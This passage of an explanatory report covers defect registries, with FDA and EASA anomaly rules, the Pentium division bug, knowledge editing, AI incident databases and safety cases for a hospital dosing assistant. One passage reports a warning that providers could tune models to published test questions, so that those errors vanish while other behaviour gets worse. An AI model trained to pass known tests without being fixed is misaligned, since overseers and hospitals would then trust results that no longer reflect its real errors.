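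The FDA expects similar information when a company applies to sell a device in the United States. In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, the agency asks whether the manufacturer has a current list of the software's bugs and access to updates. It also asks about the exact version and patch number, the reasons for choosing the component and the component's known design limitations. When the supplier releases a new version, the manufacturer should read the known error reports and search the literature and the internet for other users' experience. The agency leaves the special considerations for AI to later documents.

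An anomaly list is useful only if it matches the software version in the device. The FDA therefore recommends that test plans specify the exact version, and that the manufacturer validate the device separately for each version it allows. Ideally, the device checks its software at startup and, if it finds the wrong version, warns the operator and shuts down safely.

A second document, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), covers anomalies that remain in the finished device. It defines an unresolved anomaly as a defect that the manufacturer has decided not to fix, after judging its effect on safety and effectiveness. For each one, the manufacturer should provide:

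- a description
- how somebody found it and, where possible, its root cause
- an evaluation of its effect on safety and effectiveness, including how people use the device
- the outcome of that evaluation
- the reason, based on risk, for leaving it in place

The FDA's guidance on device software is not legally binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the regulations in other ways. *FDA's final guidance for device software functions tightens requirements for anomalies* (McCarty, 2023) reports that the FDA asked for more detail about how anomalies were discovered and their root causes than it had in its 2021 draft. These details help a reviewer judge whether a problem could be wider than described. For example, a fault that a company found by chance on one screen of a program may have the same cause as faults on other screens.

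Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reports a talk by Tom Peter, an FDA official, who described anomalies as the starting point of an investigation. If a user complains of strange behaviour that turns out to meet the specification, the company adds it to its list of known anomalies. If the investigation uncovers a defect, the company assesses the risk. It fixes a high-risk defect, verifies the fix and repeats earlier tests in case the change has broken something else, but it can leave a less serious defect for a later release.

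### Aircraft

Aviation regulators also accept products with known problems. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) describes how companies should handle them. A problem report records anomalous behaviour, a departure from the planned development process, or a deficiency in the project's documents. It is "open" if, when the regulator approves the product, nobody has formally confirmed that the problem is resolved. EASA developed the technical content with its American counterpart, the FAA, which published its own *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* in 2022. Companies may use another method if they can show it is equally safe.

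A company has to put each report in one of at least four classes:

| Class | What the problem could affect |
|---|---|
| Significant | It could lead to a catastrophic, hazardous or major failure, or break the operating rules |
| Functional | It could change how the product works, with at most a minor effect on safety |
| Process | Somebody departed from the development process, with no possible effect on safety or function |
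| Life-cycle data | A document or other project record is deficient, with no such effect |

If a report fits several classes, the company uses the highest in the table. For example, if somebody failed to complete the tests for one requirement, nobody knows whether the untested function works. EASA therefore expects the company to treat the report as significant or functional, rather than as a process problem, until it has found out.

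A supplier often doesn't know how serious its own problem is. An engine maker, for example, treats a partial loss of thrust as a minor effect, but the consequences may be much worse on a particular aircraft. The engine maker must classify the report as significant unless it can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no more than minor. A supplier must also check with another company before relying on that company's safeguard.

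The supplier then passes on the open reports with a summary. For each report, the summary must identify the affected part, describe the problem in terms the recipient will understand, and state the conditions under which it occurs. For significant and functional problems, it must also describe any safeguards and any limits on operating the product. If a significant problem has no adequate safeguard or justification, the company must resolve it before approval.

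EASA's *AMC 20-152A* has separate rules for bought-in electronics. A company needs a process that gives it access to each chip's errata and to information about the manufacturer's changes. For a complex chip, it must assess the errata relevant to its use, identify how it will prevent each one from causing harm, and verify that the safeguard works. It must also consider how the chip's functions could fail in general, not only through its listed errata. The FAA's *AC 20-152A* (2022) is the American counterpart.

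Some suppliers have no adequate list of known errors. EASA covers this case for ready-made circuit designs, which companies buy and build into their own chips. The buyer should check that the supplier discloses errors and has a way of sending updates. If the supplier does not, the buyer has to do additional development work to address the risk.

### Processor errata and the Pentium division bug

Processor makers call their anomalies errata. In February 1997 Intel listed 51 for its 60 and 66 MHz Pentium processors. The oldest production version, B1, had all 51; the next, C1, had 44; and the last, D1, had 34. Intel had no plans to fix those 34. It told designers to assume that every chip of a given version had all the errata listed for that version.

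A known fault can be harmless if it is easy to avoid. Erratum 18 concerns an instruction that converts a number to a whole number. When a program rounds up, 0.125 should become 1, but the processor returns 0. The fault affects only six numbers, and only in two of the four rounding modes. Programmers can avoid it completely by first rounding the number with a different instruction, and Intel left the fault in all three versions.

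Erratum 20 is the famous Pentium division bug. The Pentium divided numbers in steps, as in long division, but worked in base four and looked up each digit of the answer in a table. As *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains, the digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits meant the table didn't have to be exact. In decimal, for example, a processor that chose 3 instead of 2 as the first digit of 29 could make the next digit −1, because 30 − 1 = 29.

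Five of the table's 2,048 cells contained 0 instead of 2. That error was too large for later digits to correct. The processor returned a wrong answer without warning, much as a language model can state a wrong dose.

Intel's tests revealed the fault in May 1994, about a year after the Pentium went on sale. The company considered it trivial, commenting "This doesn't even qualify as an errata", and corrected the design without telling customers. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was studying prime numbers, found that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older computers gave the right one. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and colleagues, and the trade press covered the story in November.

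Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December, after weeks of bad publicity, IBM stopped shipping computers with the processor. A week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, in a recall that cost $475 million.

### One entry, field by field

Intel's *Pentium Processor Specification Update* contains an entry for the bug. The table shows the information designers could find there, with the affected versions taken from the 1997 list.

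| Field | Erratum 20 |
|---|---|
| Title | Slight precision loss in division for certain pairs of numbers |
| Operations | Division, remainder, tangent and arctangent |
| Trigger | A divisor whose binary digits begin 1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010 or 1.1101, followed by at least six ones; not every such division fails |
| Symptom | At worst, an error in about the fourth significant decimal digit; a remainder may be completely wrong |
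| Frequency | About one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers |
| Cause | Five entries missing from a lookup table |
| Unaffected uses | Division of whole numbers below 100,000; single-precision reciprocals |
| Workaround | Unnecessary for almost all users, in Intel's view; a software patch for compiler developers and replacement chips on request |
| Affected versions | B1 and C1; fixed in D1 |

The trigger is the most useful field because it describes a property of the input that a programmer can check before dividing. The processor first shifts the binary point so that every divisor lies between 1 and 2, which is why all five patterns begin with 1. Edelman (1997) later gave a new proof that every divisor at risk has the run of six ones. Programmers could therefore rely on the pattern to identify safe divisors, but not to predict which of the other divisions would fail.

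The frequency is harder to use. At 1,000 divisions a day, a rate of one in 9 billion means one error about every 25,000 years. At a million a day, that becomes one about every 25 years, and at a billion a day, one every nine days. These figures assume random numbers, but a real program may divide by the same few numbers all day. If one of those divisions triggers the bug, the answer will be wrong every time the program repeats it. Intel acknowledged that the risk depends on the data, on how many divisions a program performs and on what it does with the results. Edelman thought it might be infeasible to evaluate the risk to users as a whole.

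Random black-box testing could have revealed the fault. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which takes seven and a half hours at a million divisions a second. Checking each answer by multiplying it by the divisor would also take little compute. But few buyers would have thought to test division for that long, and they would have had to do the same for each of the processor's other operations. A buyer who has the erratum can directly test the divisors that can trigger the fault.

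### From an entry to a decision

When a new entry appears, a manufacturer can assess it in five steps:

1. Check whether the product contains an affected version.
2. Determine whether the product can reach the trigger in actual use.
3. If it can, work out what would happen to the patient, passenger or user.
4. Choose whether to avoid the trigger, install a correction or accept the anomaly.
5. Verify any safeguard, record the reasons and tell users what they need to know.

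Suppose a hospital in 1995 ran a simple dose calculator on a 66 MHz Pentium, version C1. The program divided each prescribed dose by the child's weight and warned if the result exceeded the limit in milligrams per kilogram. Version C1 has the division bug, so the entry applies.

Whether the calculator could meet the trigger condition depends on what staff typed in. If the program accepted only doses in whole milligrams and weights in whole kilograms, all the numbers would be whole and below 100,000. According to Intel's entry, such numbers cannot produce an error, so the hospital could stop investigating.

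If the program accepted weights to the nearest 10 grams, it could trigger the error. A weight of 17.99 kg begins 10001.111111 in binary. Moving the point four places left gives 1.0001111111, which is 1.0001, one of the five patterns, followed by six ones. Dividing by 17.99 might therefore fail, depending on the dose.

The harm would still be negligible. For a dose of 300 mg, the right answer is about 16.68 mg per kilogram, and the bug could change it by less than 0.01. A change that small could push a result across the limit only if the dose were already almost exactly at the limit. The hospital could reasonably accept the anomaly and record why.

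Another program on the same chip might need a different decision if it used the remainder instruction with fractional numbers to schedule the next dose. The whole result could then be wrong, and a patient might get a dose at the wrong time. The developer could avoid the instruction or rebuild the program with a corrected compiler. Installing a D1 chip would also remove the bug, but the hospital would then have to check the 34 errata listed for D1.

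A developer who adds a safeguard has to test it. The developer of the scheduling program could run it with divisors that match the five patterns and compare the results with those from another make of processor. Ordinary test data would be of little use because they would probably contain no division that fails.

The hospital would have to repeat the second and third steps if it later let staff enter weights in grams or started using the calculator for a drug with a much narrower safety margin. It would also have to keep reading Intel's updates, since Intel can add entries for an unchanged chip as people discover more of its faults.

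### What a missing entry means

An entry for a confirmed anomaly is strong evidence that the component has the fault it describes, but the absence of an entry is much weaker evidence that the component doesn't have a fault. A manufacturer who looked for known faults in the Pentium's division in the summer of 1994 would probably have found nothing, although Intel had known about one since May. Registries also cannot list faults that nobody has found, including those so rare that they would take thousands of years to appear.

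The number of entries in a registry is a poor measure of a component's quality. Intel's 51 errata partly reflect how thoroughly the company and its customers had examined the processor. Another supplier might list none because it had sold few chips or kept no records. A buyer who chose the part with the shorter list would favour suppliers that search less or disclose less.

Published registry entries can also contain mistakes. Intel said the division bug occurred because a script error had left five entries out of a table. Thirty years later, *Intel's $475 million error* reported that a microscopic examination of the chip had found 16 entries missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. The other 11 had no effect on any result, so Intel's description of the trigger was still reliable, and designers who had used it to avoid the bug didn't need to change anything. But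 the stated cause would have misled an engineer trying to prevent similar bugs in a new processor.

For these reasons, regulators don't let manufacturers rely on a registry alone. If a failure of the device's software could probably kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also wants assurance that the supplier developed the component properly, which the manufacturer might get by reviewing the supplier's design and test records. The manufacturer should also show how it would keep the device working if the supplier changed the component or stopped supporting it.

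Many suppliers won't show their records to customers, but the FDA lets a supplier send confidential information directly to the agency in a "master file". If the device manufacturer can't get the assurance in any form, and the remaining risk is unacceptable after all its safeguards, the component may be unsuitable for the device. The Johner Institute thinks many off-the-shelf components cannot meet the demand for development evidence, so their buyers have to rely on safeguards in the rest of the device. It also warns against suppliers who advertise components as certified to IEC 62304. The standard governs how a company develops software, so a certificate is not evidence of a particular product's quality.

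According to EASA, a company that buys a ready-made circuit design should examine the list of known errors, how the supplier verified the design, whether that verification covered the intended use, and how reliably the design has worked in similar uses. A short error list means more if the supplier has tested the design thoroughly and many customers have used it in the same way.

Buyers still need to test, and the FDA accepts that black-box tests of a purchased component can support some claims about it. But because the device manufacturer doesn't know the component's internal logic, a new version could affect other parts of the device in unexpected ways. The agency therefore recommends repeating the tests of the whole system. Craven reports that Peter warned in his talk that companies rely too much on testing to find defects and should also try to prevent them during development.

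While some suppliers disclose too little, open-source projects can disclose more than a manufacturer can easily review. A popular library may have hundreds of open issues on a public website where anyone can add one. Real defects are mixed in with questions, duplicate reports and feature requests, and often nobody has confirmed them or recorded which versions they affect. If a manufacturer needed 15 minutes to assess each of 400 issues, the first review would take 100 hours, and new issues would keep arriving.

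Companies with many reports have to sort them before studying any in depth. At the same conference, Jad Wafeeq of the device maker Abbott recommended using a standard checklist for every defect and doing an early risk assessment before searching for causes. He also suggested including someone from the clinical or product team, who can keep the discussion on patient safety. Such a review works only if the reports contain enough information. "Division sometimes gives strange results" would accurately describe the Pentium bug, but a manufacturer couldn't tell from it whether a dose calculator was at risk.

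## Whether a registry of factual errors could work for language models

Intel's entry for the Pentium division bug gave engineers enough information to work out whether a dose calculator was at risk. An entry like that is useful only under certain conditions:

- The component has a fixed version, so an error in one copy is in all the others and stays there.
- Other people can reproduce the error.
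- Someone can describe the trigger precisely enough for users to recognize it in advance.
- The list is short enough to review.
- A fix or workaround exists and keeps working.
- Somebody has a duty to report errors and keep the list up to date.

Intel told customers nothing about the bug for months, but otherwise the Pentium met these conditions. The hospital's assistant is a much harder case.

### Models that change under the same name

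Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether language models keep behaving the same way over time. The experiment measured bias rather than factual errors, but the changes it found could also make an old registry entry wrong. In September 2025, Facchini asked four models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and the company hosting a third had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Facchini gave the same prompts to the fourth, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was still available. Its preferences across nine comparisons, such as French names against American ones, differed from the year before by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), though no single difference was significant in the strictest test.

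Claude Fable 5.1's responses changed within five weeks. In September 2026 it gave founders from elite universities 0.71 standard deviations more money than other founders. In October the gap was 0.88. Facchini could not tell from outside whether a provider had changed a model itself or only the way it ran the model.

Providers acknowledge both kinds of change. OpenAI adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year and warns that this can alter a model's output. In July 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and the same weights. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model, and the promised notice periods appear only in documentation that the companies can edit:

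| Company | Minimum notice it promises | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet; Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |
| Together AI (host of DeepSeek-V3.1) | 2 to 3 weeks | A removal date only |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers. All nine offer versioned names, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in a published test. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases in nineteen months. A temporary fault can also cause errors that later disappear. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4's performance in August 2025 and that Anthropic later described in a public report.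 A registry entry written while those bugs were active might have described an error that no longer occurred afterward.

Providers could solve much of this problem. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that nothing has changed. A hospital could also run an open model on its own computers and decide when to replace it. Of the hospital's options, this is most like buying a chip with a version number printed on it.

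### Reproducing an error and describing its trigger

Because a model's answers vary randomly, a registry entry would have to include a failure rate. If a model gives the wrong dose 3% of the time when asked a certain question, a hospital that asks it once will probably see the right answer and may dismiss the entry. The hospital would need to ask 99 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

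A registry would be most useful for persistent errors, which are easier to reproduce than intermittent ones. A hospital would miss these errors if it checked only for consistency, by asking the same question several times.

An example from Kim and colleagues shows what a trigger might look like. The problem asks how many teaspoons of sugar someone used to make coffee, given that the teaspoons of sugar and cups of water were in the ratio 15 to 1 and totaled 736. The correct answer is 690. A small Qwen model converted the cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for, and answered 360. On problems of this form, 86% of its failures occurred when the number for water in the ratio was 1.

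A registry could record this error as "may convert units unnecessarily when a ratio includes one cup", but the researchers did not vary the units, so nobody knows whether the model would make the same mistake with tablespoons and litres. The Pentium's division bug had a clear boundary because any divisor without one of five bit patterns was safe. No one has found such a boundary for a language model's errors, and rewording a question can change whether the answer is right.

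### How long the list would be

Intel listed 51 errata for its early Pentiums. A list of a language model's individual errors could be thousands of times longer. The search program that Song and colleagues built found errors at 0.6 cents each, so finding about 167,000 of them would cost $1,000. Assessing them all at 15 minutes each would take one person about 25 years.

Even if the hospital ignored entries unrelated to medicine, it could still have thousands to review. If its assistant gave a dangerous dose in only one in 100,000 of the 2.4 billion possible cases counted earlier, the registry would have 24,000 entries for those errors, which would take 6,000 hours to review. Staff would never ask most of the questions in those entries.

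### Editing a fact inside the model

A registry is more useful if someone can correct the errors it lists. Retraining a whole model to correct a few facts is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a finished model. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an edited model to give the new fact when asked the original question, to answer consistently when the question is reworded or depends on the fact indirectly, and to answer unrelated questions exactly as before.

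One of the best-known methods, ROME, dates from 2022. It treats a weight matrix W in one layer as a kind of lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject, such as a drug, goes in, and a vector Wk that carries information about the subject comes out. To change a drug's dose from 15 to 10 mg per kilogram, a program takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on several short texts that mention the drug and averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the drug's name. The result is k.
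2. It searches for an output vector v that would make the model write the new dose.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarizes the vectors that the layer receives from ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the drug's name now leads to the new dose. The output for any other input x also changes, in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹x, so an edit to one drug may alter answers about drugs that the model represents similarly.

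The facts hospitals want to correct are also less independent than this method assumes. *MedREK* (2025) points out that a revised guideline or a newly discovered drug interaction often affects several related facts, but that most methods for editing medical models were designed to change one fact at a time.

### Whether an edit carries over to other questions

Early tests made editing look more reliable than it was. The usual test gives the model the correct answer token by token and checks only whether it predicts each next token. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with letting the model write its own answer. ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on one set of questions and from 74.4% to 41.1% on reworded versions. MEMIT, a related method that can make many edits at once, fell from 92.9% to 55.2% on the original questions.

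*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that an edit may create a shortcut to certain words without changing what the model treats as true. In its example, the researchers edited a model with either "X is Y" or "X is not Y", then asked it to complete "X is" or "X is not". The model tended to produce Y whichever edit and prompt they used. If the same thing happened in a hospital's AI assistant, an edit recording that a drug is not safe for infants could make the assistant more likely to call it safe.

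The most relevant test for a hospital is *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), which covers cancer treatments. The researchers added 283 comparisons between treatments, published since the start of 2025, to five small models in weekly batches. They tried twelve methods, including editing, further training and document retrieval. They tested each comparison with several kinds of question. If the new fact was that treatment A is inferior to treatment B, for example, they asked the original question, a reworded one and a reversed one (is B superior to A?). They also asked for an open comparison and a treatment recommendation that depended on the fact.

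Most methods greatly improved answers to the original and reworded questions. They improved answers to reversed questions much less, and no method meaningfully improved answers to requests for open comparisons or recommendations, which are closest to what a nurse asks. A language model graded the answers to these requests, but its scores agreed well with those of two clinicians. Larger models might do better, though the study did not test any.

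One possible reason is that a model can retrieve most facts through more than one set of layers, as Hochman and colleagues found. Editing one set may leave the old fact retrievable through another.

### Side effects of repeated edits

A provider that used a registry would have to make many edits to the same model. According to the review of earlier work in *KLOD* (2026), a model may lose earlier edits as new ones accumulate, and its reasoning and question answering can also get worse.

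Newer methods reduce the damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) compares how several methods affect a model's other abilities. AlphaEdit and RECT noticeably lowered scores on programming and science questions, while the paper's new method kept scores stable on all six tests. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, which means it became only slightly worse at predicting text. But correcting the 24,000 hypothetical dose errors would require 24 times as many edits.

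A hospital that uses a model over a network can't edit it to correct an error, and the provider can't make one edit that suits every customer if their formularies list different doses. An edited model is also a new version, so earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

### Giving the model the correct text

The hospital could instead attach the current formulary entry to each question. This requires no access to the weights, and the pharmacists can update the text whenever they like.

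In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models update medical recommendations when given new evidence. They used 1,709 changes to medical guidelines, including 152 to doses or schedules. For each change, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but fully applied the change in only 77.9%. A common error was leaving out a condition, such as which patients the new advice applies to.

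Some of these omissions were minor. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, which were not randomly sampled, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Telling one small model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that fully applied the change.

The hospital would have an easier task because it could leave the old entry out. But supplying the right text would not be enough to close a registry entry. The hospital would also have to test the answers again, as a device maker verifies a safeguard against an erratum.

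### Databases of incidents and flaws

Several organizations already collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of actual harm and of hazards that could cause it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of vulnerabilities and hazards, so its scope is closer to an errata list's. Both cover systems from any developer.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two databases with ten other reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product in order to fix a flaw. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A hospital could use either database to find ideas for tests. But if an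 entry doesn't identify the version, the hospital can't check whether its own product contains the affected component, which is the first step in assessing the entry.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several companies' models. A pharmacist who found a dangerous dose in one model's answer would have to notify each developer separately.

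Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that accepts any kind of flaw, not just security problems, following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. A hospital could use it to report that a model gave a wrong dose. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces a machine-readable report that the user can send to several developers and databases at once. The project doesn't store the reports or maintain a list of confirmed errors, so the hospital couldn't use it to look up errors that others had found.

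### Invented citations in court filings

The best-known collection of language models' factual errors is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which this was only alleged. The database had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The number of cases has fallen in each quarter of 2026, from 462 in the first to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models and tools.

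Charlotin can build such a list because a false citation is easy to prove. Anyone can look up the case and find that it doesn't exist. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to check, but nobody has a similar reason to check most answers about drug doses.

The entries rarely identify the model. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer, and in 466 of them the field for the AI tool contained only "Implied" or "Unidentified". The database also provides no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. A hospital couldn't use the database to decide whether its own model is affected.

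The errors fall into very few classes, however. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 of them by the company LawDistrict. Invented citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Looking up every case and comparing it with what the filing claims deals with nearly all of these, whatever the model or version. If the hospital's assistant cites studies to support a dose, the hospital should check them in the same way.

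### Duties to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to notify the authorities of a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, but not errors that led to no harm, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time. If the system is a medical device, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. The article doesn't provide for a public list, so a hospital could not look up reports about the model it uses.

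Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a new model. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers publish measured results on safety. These are mostly overall scores for categories of behaviour, so a hospital can't use them to work out which questions to avoid. It is often unclear which version of a model the results describe. In its GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can use, but some of its figures combine results from several internal versions.

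Outsiders could compile the missing list, but six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

### Registering classes of error

A registry of error classes might avoid many of these problems. It could have one entry for a family of drugs with similar names, another for unit conversions and a third for events after the model's training. Each entry would cover thousands of individual errors, so the list could be short enough to read.

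Some kinds of error may also persist from one model version to the next. In Facchini's study, all 16 sets of results, from five developers over 13 months, favoured founders from elite universities. The size of the preference varied, but newer models still favoured the same group. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models. Models learn from much of the same text, so some kinds of factual error may persist in the same way. The legal database provides some evidence of this, since courts keep finding the same three kinds of error in filings prepared with different tools.

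The strongest argument for registering classes is that they show testers where to look, as Intel's entry did for division on the Pentium.

### An entry for the hospital assistant

The following entry uses invented figures. It covers the antibiotic dosed at 15 mg per kilogram and other drugs that the formulary doses by weight.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Child's weight in pounds treated as kilograms |
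| Affected system | Model version of 3 November 2026 with version 7 of the hospital's instructions |
| Trigger | A request for a weight-based dose that gives the weight in pounds ("lb", "lbs", "pounds" or "#") |
| Example | For a child of 44 lb, the assistant answers 660 mg instead of 300 mg |
| Failure criterion | A dose more than 5% away from the formulary's |
| Frequency | 18 failures in 600 differently worded questions, or 3% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 5%) |
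| Repeatability | For 11 of the 18 questions, at least half of 20 further answers were wrong |
| Comparison | No failures on the same 600 questions with weights in kilograms |
| Exposure | About 40 of the 10,000 daily queries |
| Possible harm | A dose 2.2 times too high, which is most dangerous for drugs with a narrow safety margin |
| Workaround | An ordinary program converts pounds to kilograms before the question reaches the model |
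| Test of the workaround | No failures in 12,000 new questions |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or when the model, the instructions or the conversion program changes |
| Responsible person | The medication safety pharmacist |

At a failure rate of 3%, the assistant would give 1.2 wrong doses a day to staff who use pounds. The hospital allows one dangerous dose every ten days, so it would have to act even if only a tenth of these errors were dangerous.

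A random sample of 300,000 queries would include only about 1,200 with weights in pounds. Once the hospital knows the trigger, it can write as many such questions as it wants, and a program can check the answers against the formulary. At a fifth of a cent each, 12,000 answers would cost $24. If none were wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 4,000, or one wrong dose every 100 days, provided the test questions resemble those that staff ask.

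Another hospital could also use the entry. If its software accepts weights only in kilograms, its staff can't trigger the error, and the hospital can record that. If the hospital uses a different model, it can't rely on the entry's failure rate, but it can run the same 600 questions in under an hour.

### How a class entry can mislead

The entry above is useful because its trigger is narrow. An entry like "The assistant sometimes makes mistakes with units" would apply to every hospital but be too vague to help any of them decide what to do. Narrower triggers require more entries, though, so the registry would also need entries for weights in stones, doses in micrograms and questions that give a number without a unit.

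A narrow trigger is also less likely to apply to the next model. Kim and colleagues tested three models, all of which made repeated mistakes in school mathematics, but different values caused most of the failures in each. The description "errors in arithmetic" would have fit all three, but an engineer who used only one model's trigger to test another could have missed the second model's main weakness.

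An error can change form when a new version replaces an old one. In Facchini's study, DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite and other universities at similar rates, with a gap of 7 percentage points, but gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them far more often, with a gap of 33 points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. Similarly, a new version of the assistant might convert pounds correctly but refuse to answer or omit a warning.

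Publishing an entry may also make it less informative. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could tune their models to a known set of test questions while other behaviour gets worse. Training a model on the 600 published questions might remove those errors without correcting how it handles pounds. The hospital would therefore need to write new questions for each test.

The most serious objection is that the registry would leave out classes of error that nobody has found yet. People find classes of error where they look and where errors are easy to prove, which is why the legal list is so long. An assistant might handle every registered class correctly and still give the wrong dose of a rare drug for a reason no one has thought of. A hospital could reasonably use the registry to choose extra tests, but it couldn't skip testing a group of drugs just because the registry had no entry for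 them.

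## Assuring the whole system when the model cannot be certified

Neither testing nor a registry can show that the hospital's language model gives at most one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers. But a wrong dose can only do harm if someone acts on it. The hospital could accept a model that makes more errors than the limit allows, and stop most of those errors before they reach staff. It would then need evidence about the whole system: the model, the programs around it, the formulary, and the people who ask the questions and check the answers.

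Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The agency assesses a program only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards depend on where the program runs.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for the safety of a general-purpose model in any setting, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb, and "downstream" for the safety of a system in its actual context of use. The developer of the hospital's model can do upstream work, but it doesn't know the hospital's formulary, patients or routines, so the hospital has to do the downstream work. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering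 the whole system before looking for hazards in the AI component.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the model as little as possible. Simpler programs, which they call guards, check what the model does and intervene if necessary. They note that engineers developed very similar methods years ago for using off-the-shelf components in critical systems. The alternative is to make the model itself trustworthy through training, built-in guardrails and examination.

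### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power, defence and car-making have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) require the argument to be defensible, so it has to withstand challenges from a regulator or a sceptical pharmacist.

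A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, and evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument links them in steps, each deriving one claim from narrower claims or from evidence, up to a single top claim.

Before writing any claims, the hospital has to list what could go wrong. Engineers often use guide words for this, asking what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For the assistant, a wrong output could be a dose ten times too high, and an absent one could be a missing warning about a drug interaction.

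The top claim might be that at most one in 100,000 answers shown to staff contains a dose that could injure the patient. It would apply to named wards, one version of the model and the formulary in force on the day. The table outlines the claims that support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers only questions about doses in the formulary | Tests with permitted and forbidden questions | A forbidden question worded like a permitted one |
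| Each answer quotes the current entry for the right drug | A word-for-word comparison with the formulary | Two drugs with similar names |
| Every displayed dose is within the limits in a rule table | Proofreading of the table and tests of the program | A wrong weight for the patient |
| Pharmacists catch most errors in the answers they review | Trials with planted errors | Reviewers who check less because errors are rare |
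| Together, these measures meet the limit | A marked random sample of displayed answers | Questions that defeat several measures at once |
| The evidence still applies | Version records and a registry of known errors | An unannounced change to the model |

### Narrowing the permitted questions

The hospital could limit the assistant to questions about doses of drugs in the formulary and have it refer all other questions to a pharmacist. Pharmacists could then define a failure more completely, because the formulary would cover nearly every permitted question. Testers would also have a smaller range of inputs to cover. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it feasible to identify the hazards of a system with a specific function, whereas a general-purpose model might do almost anything.

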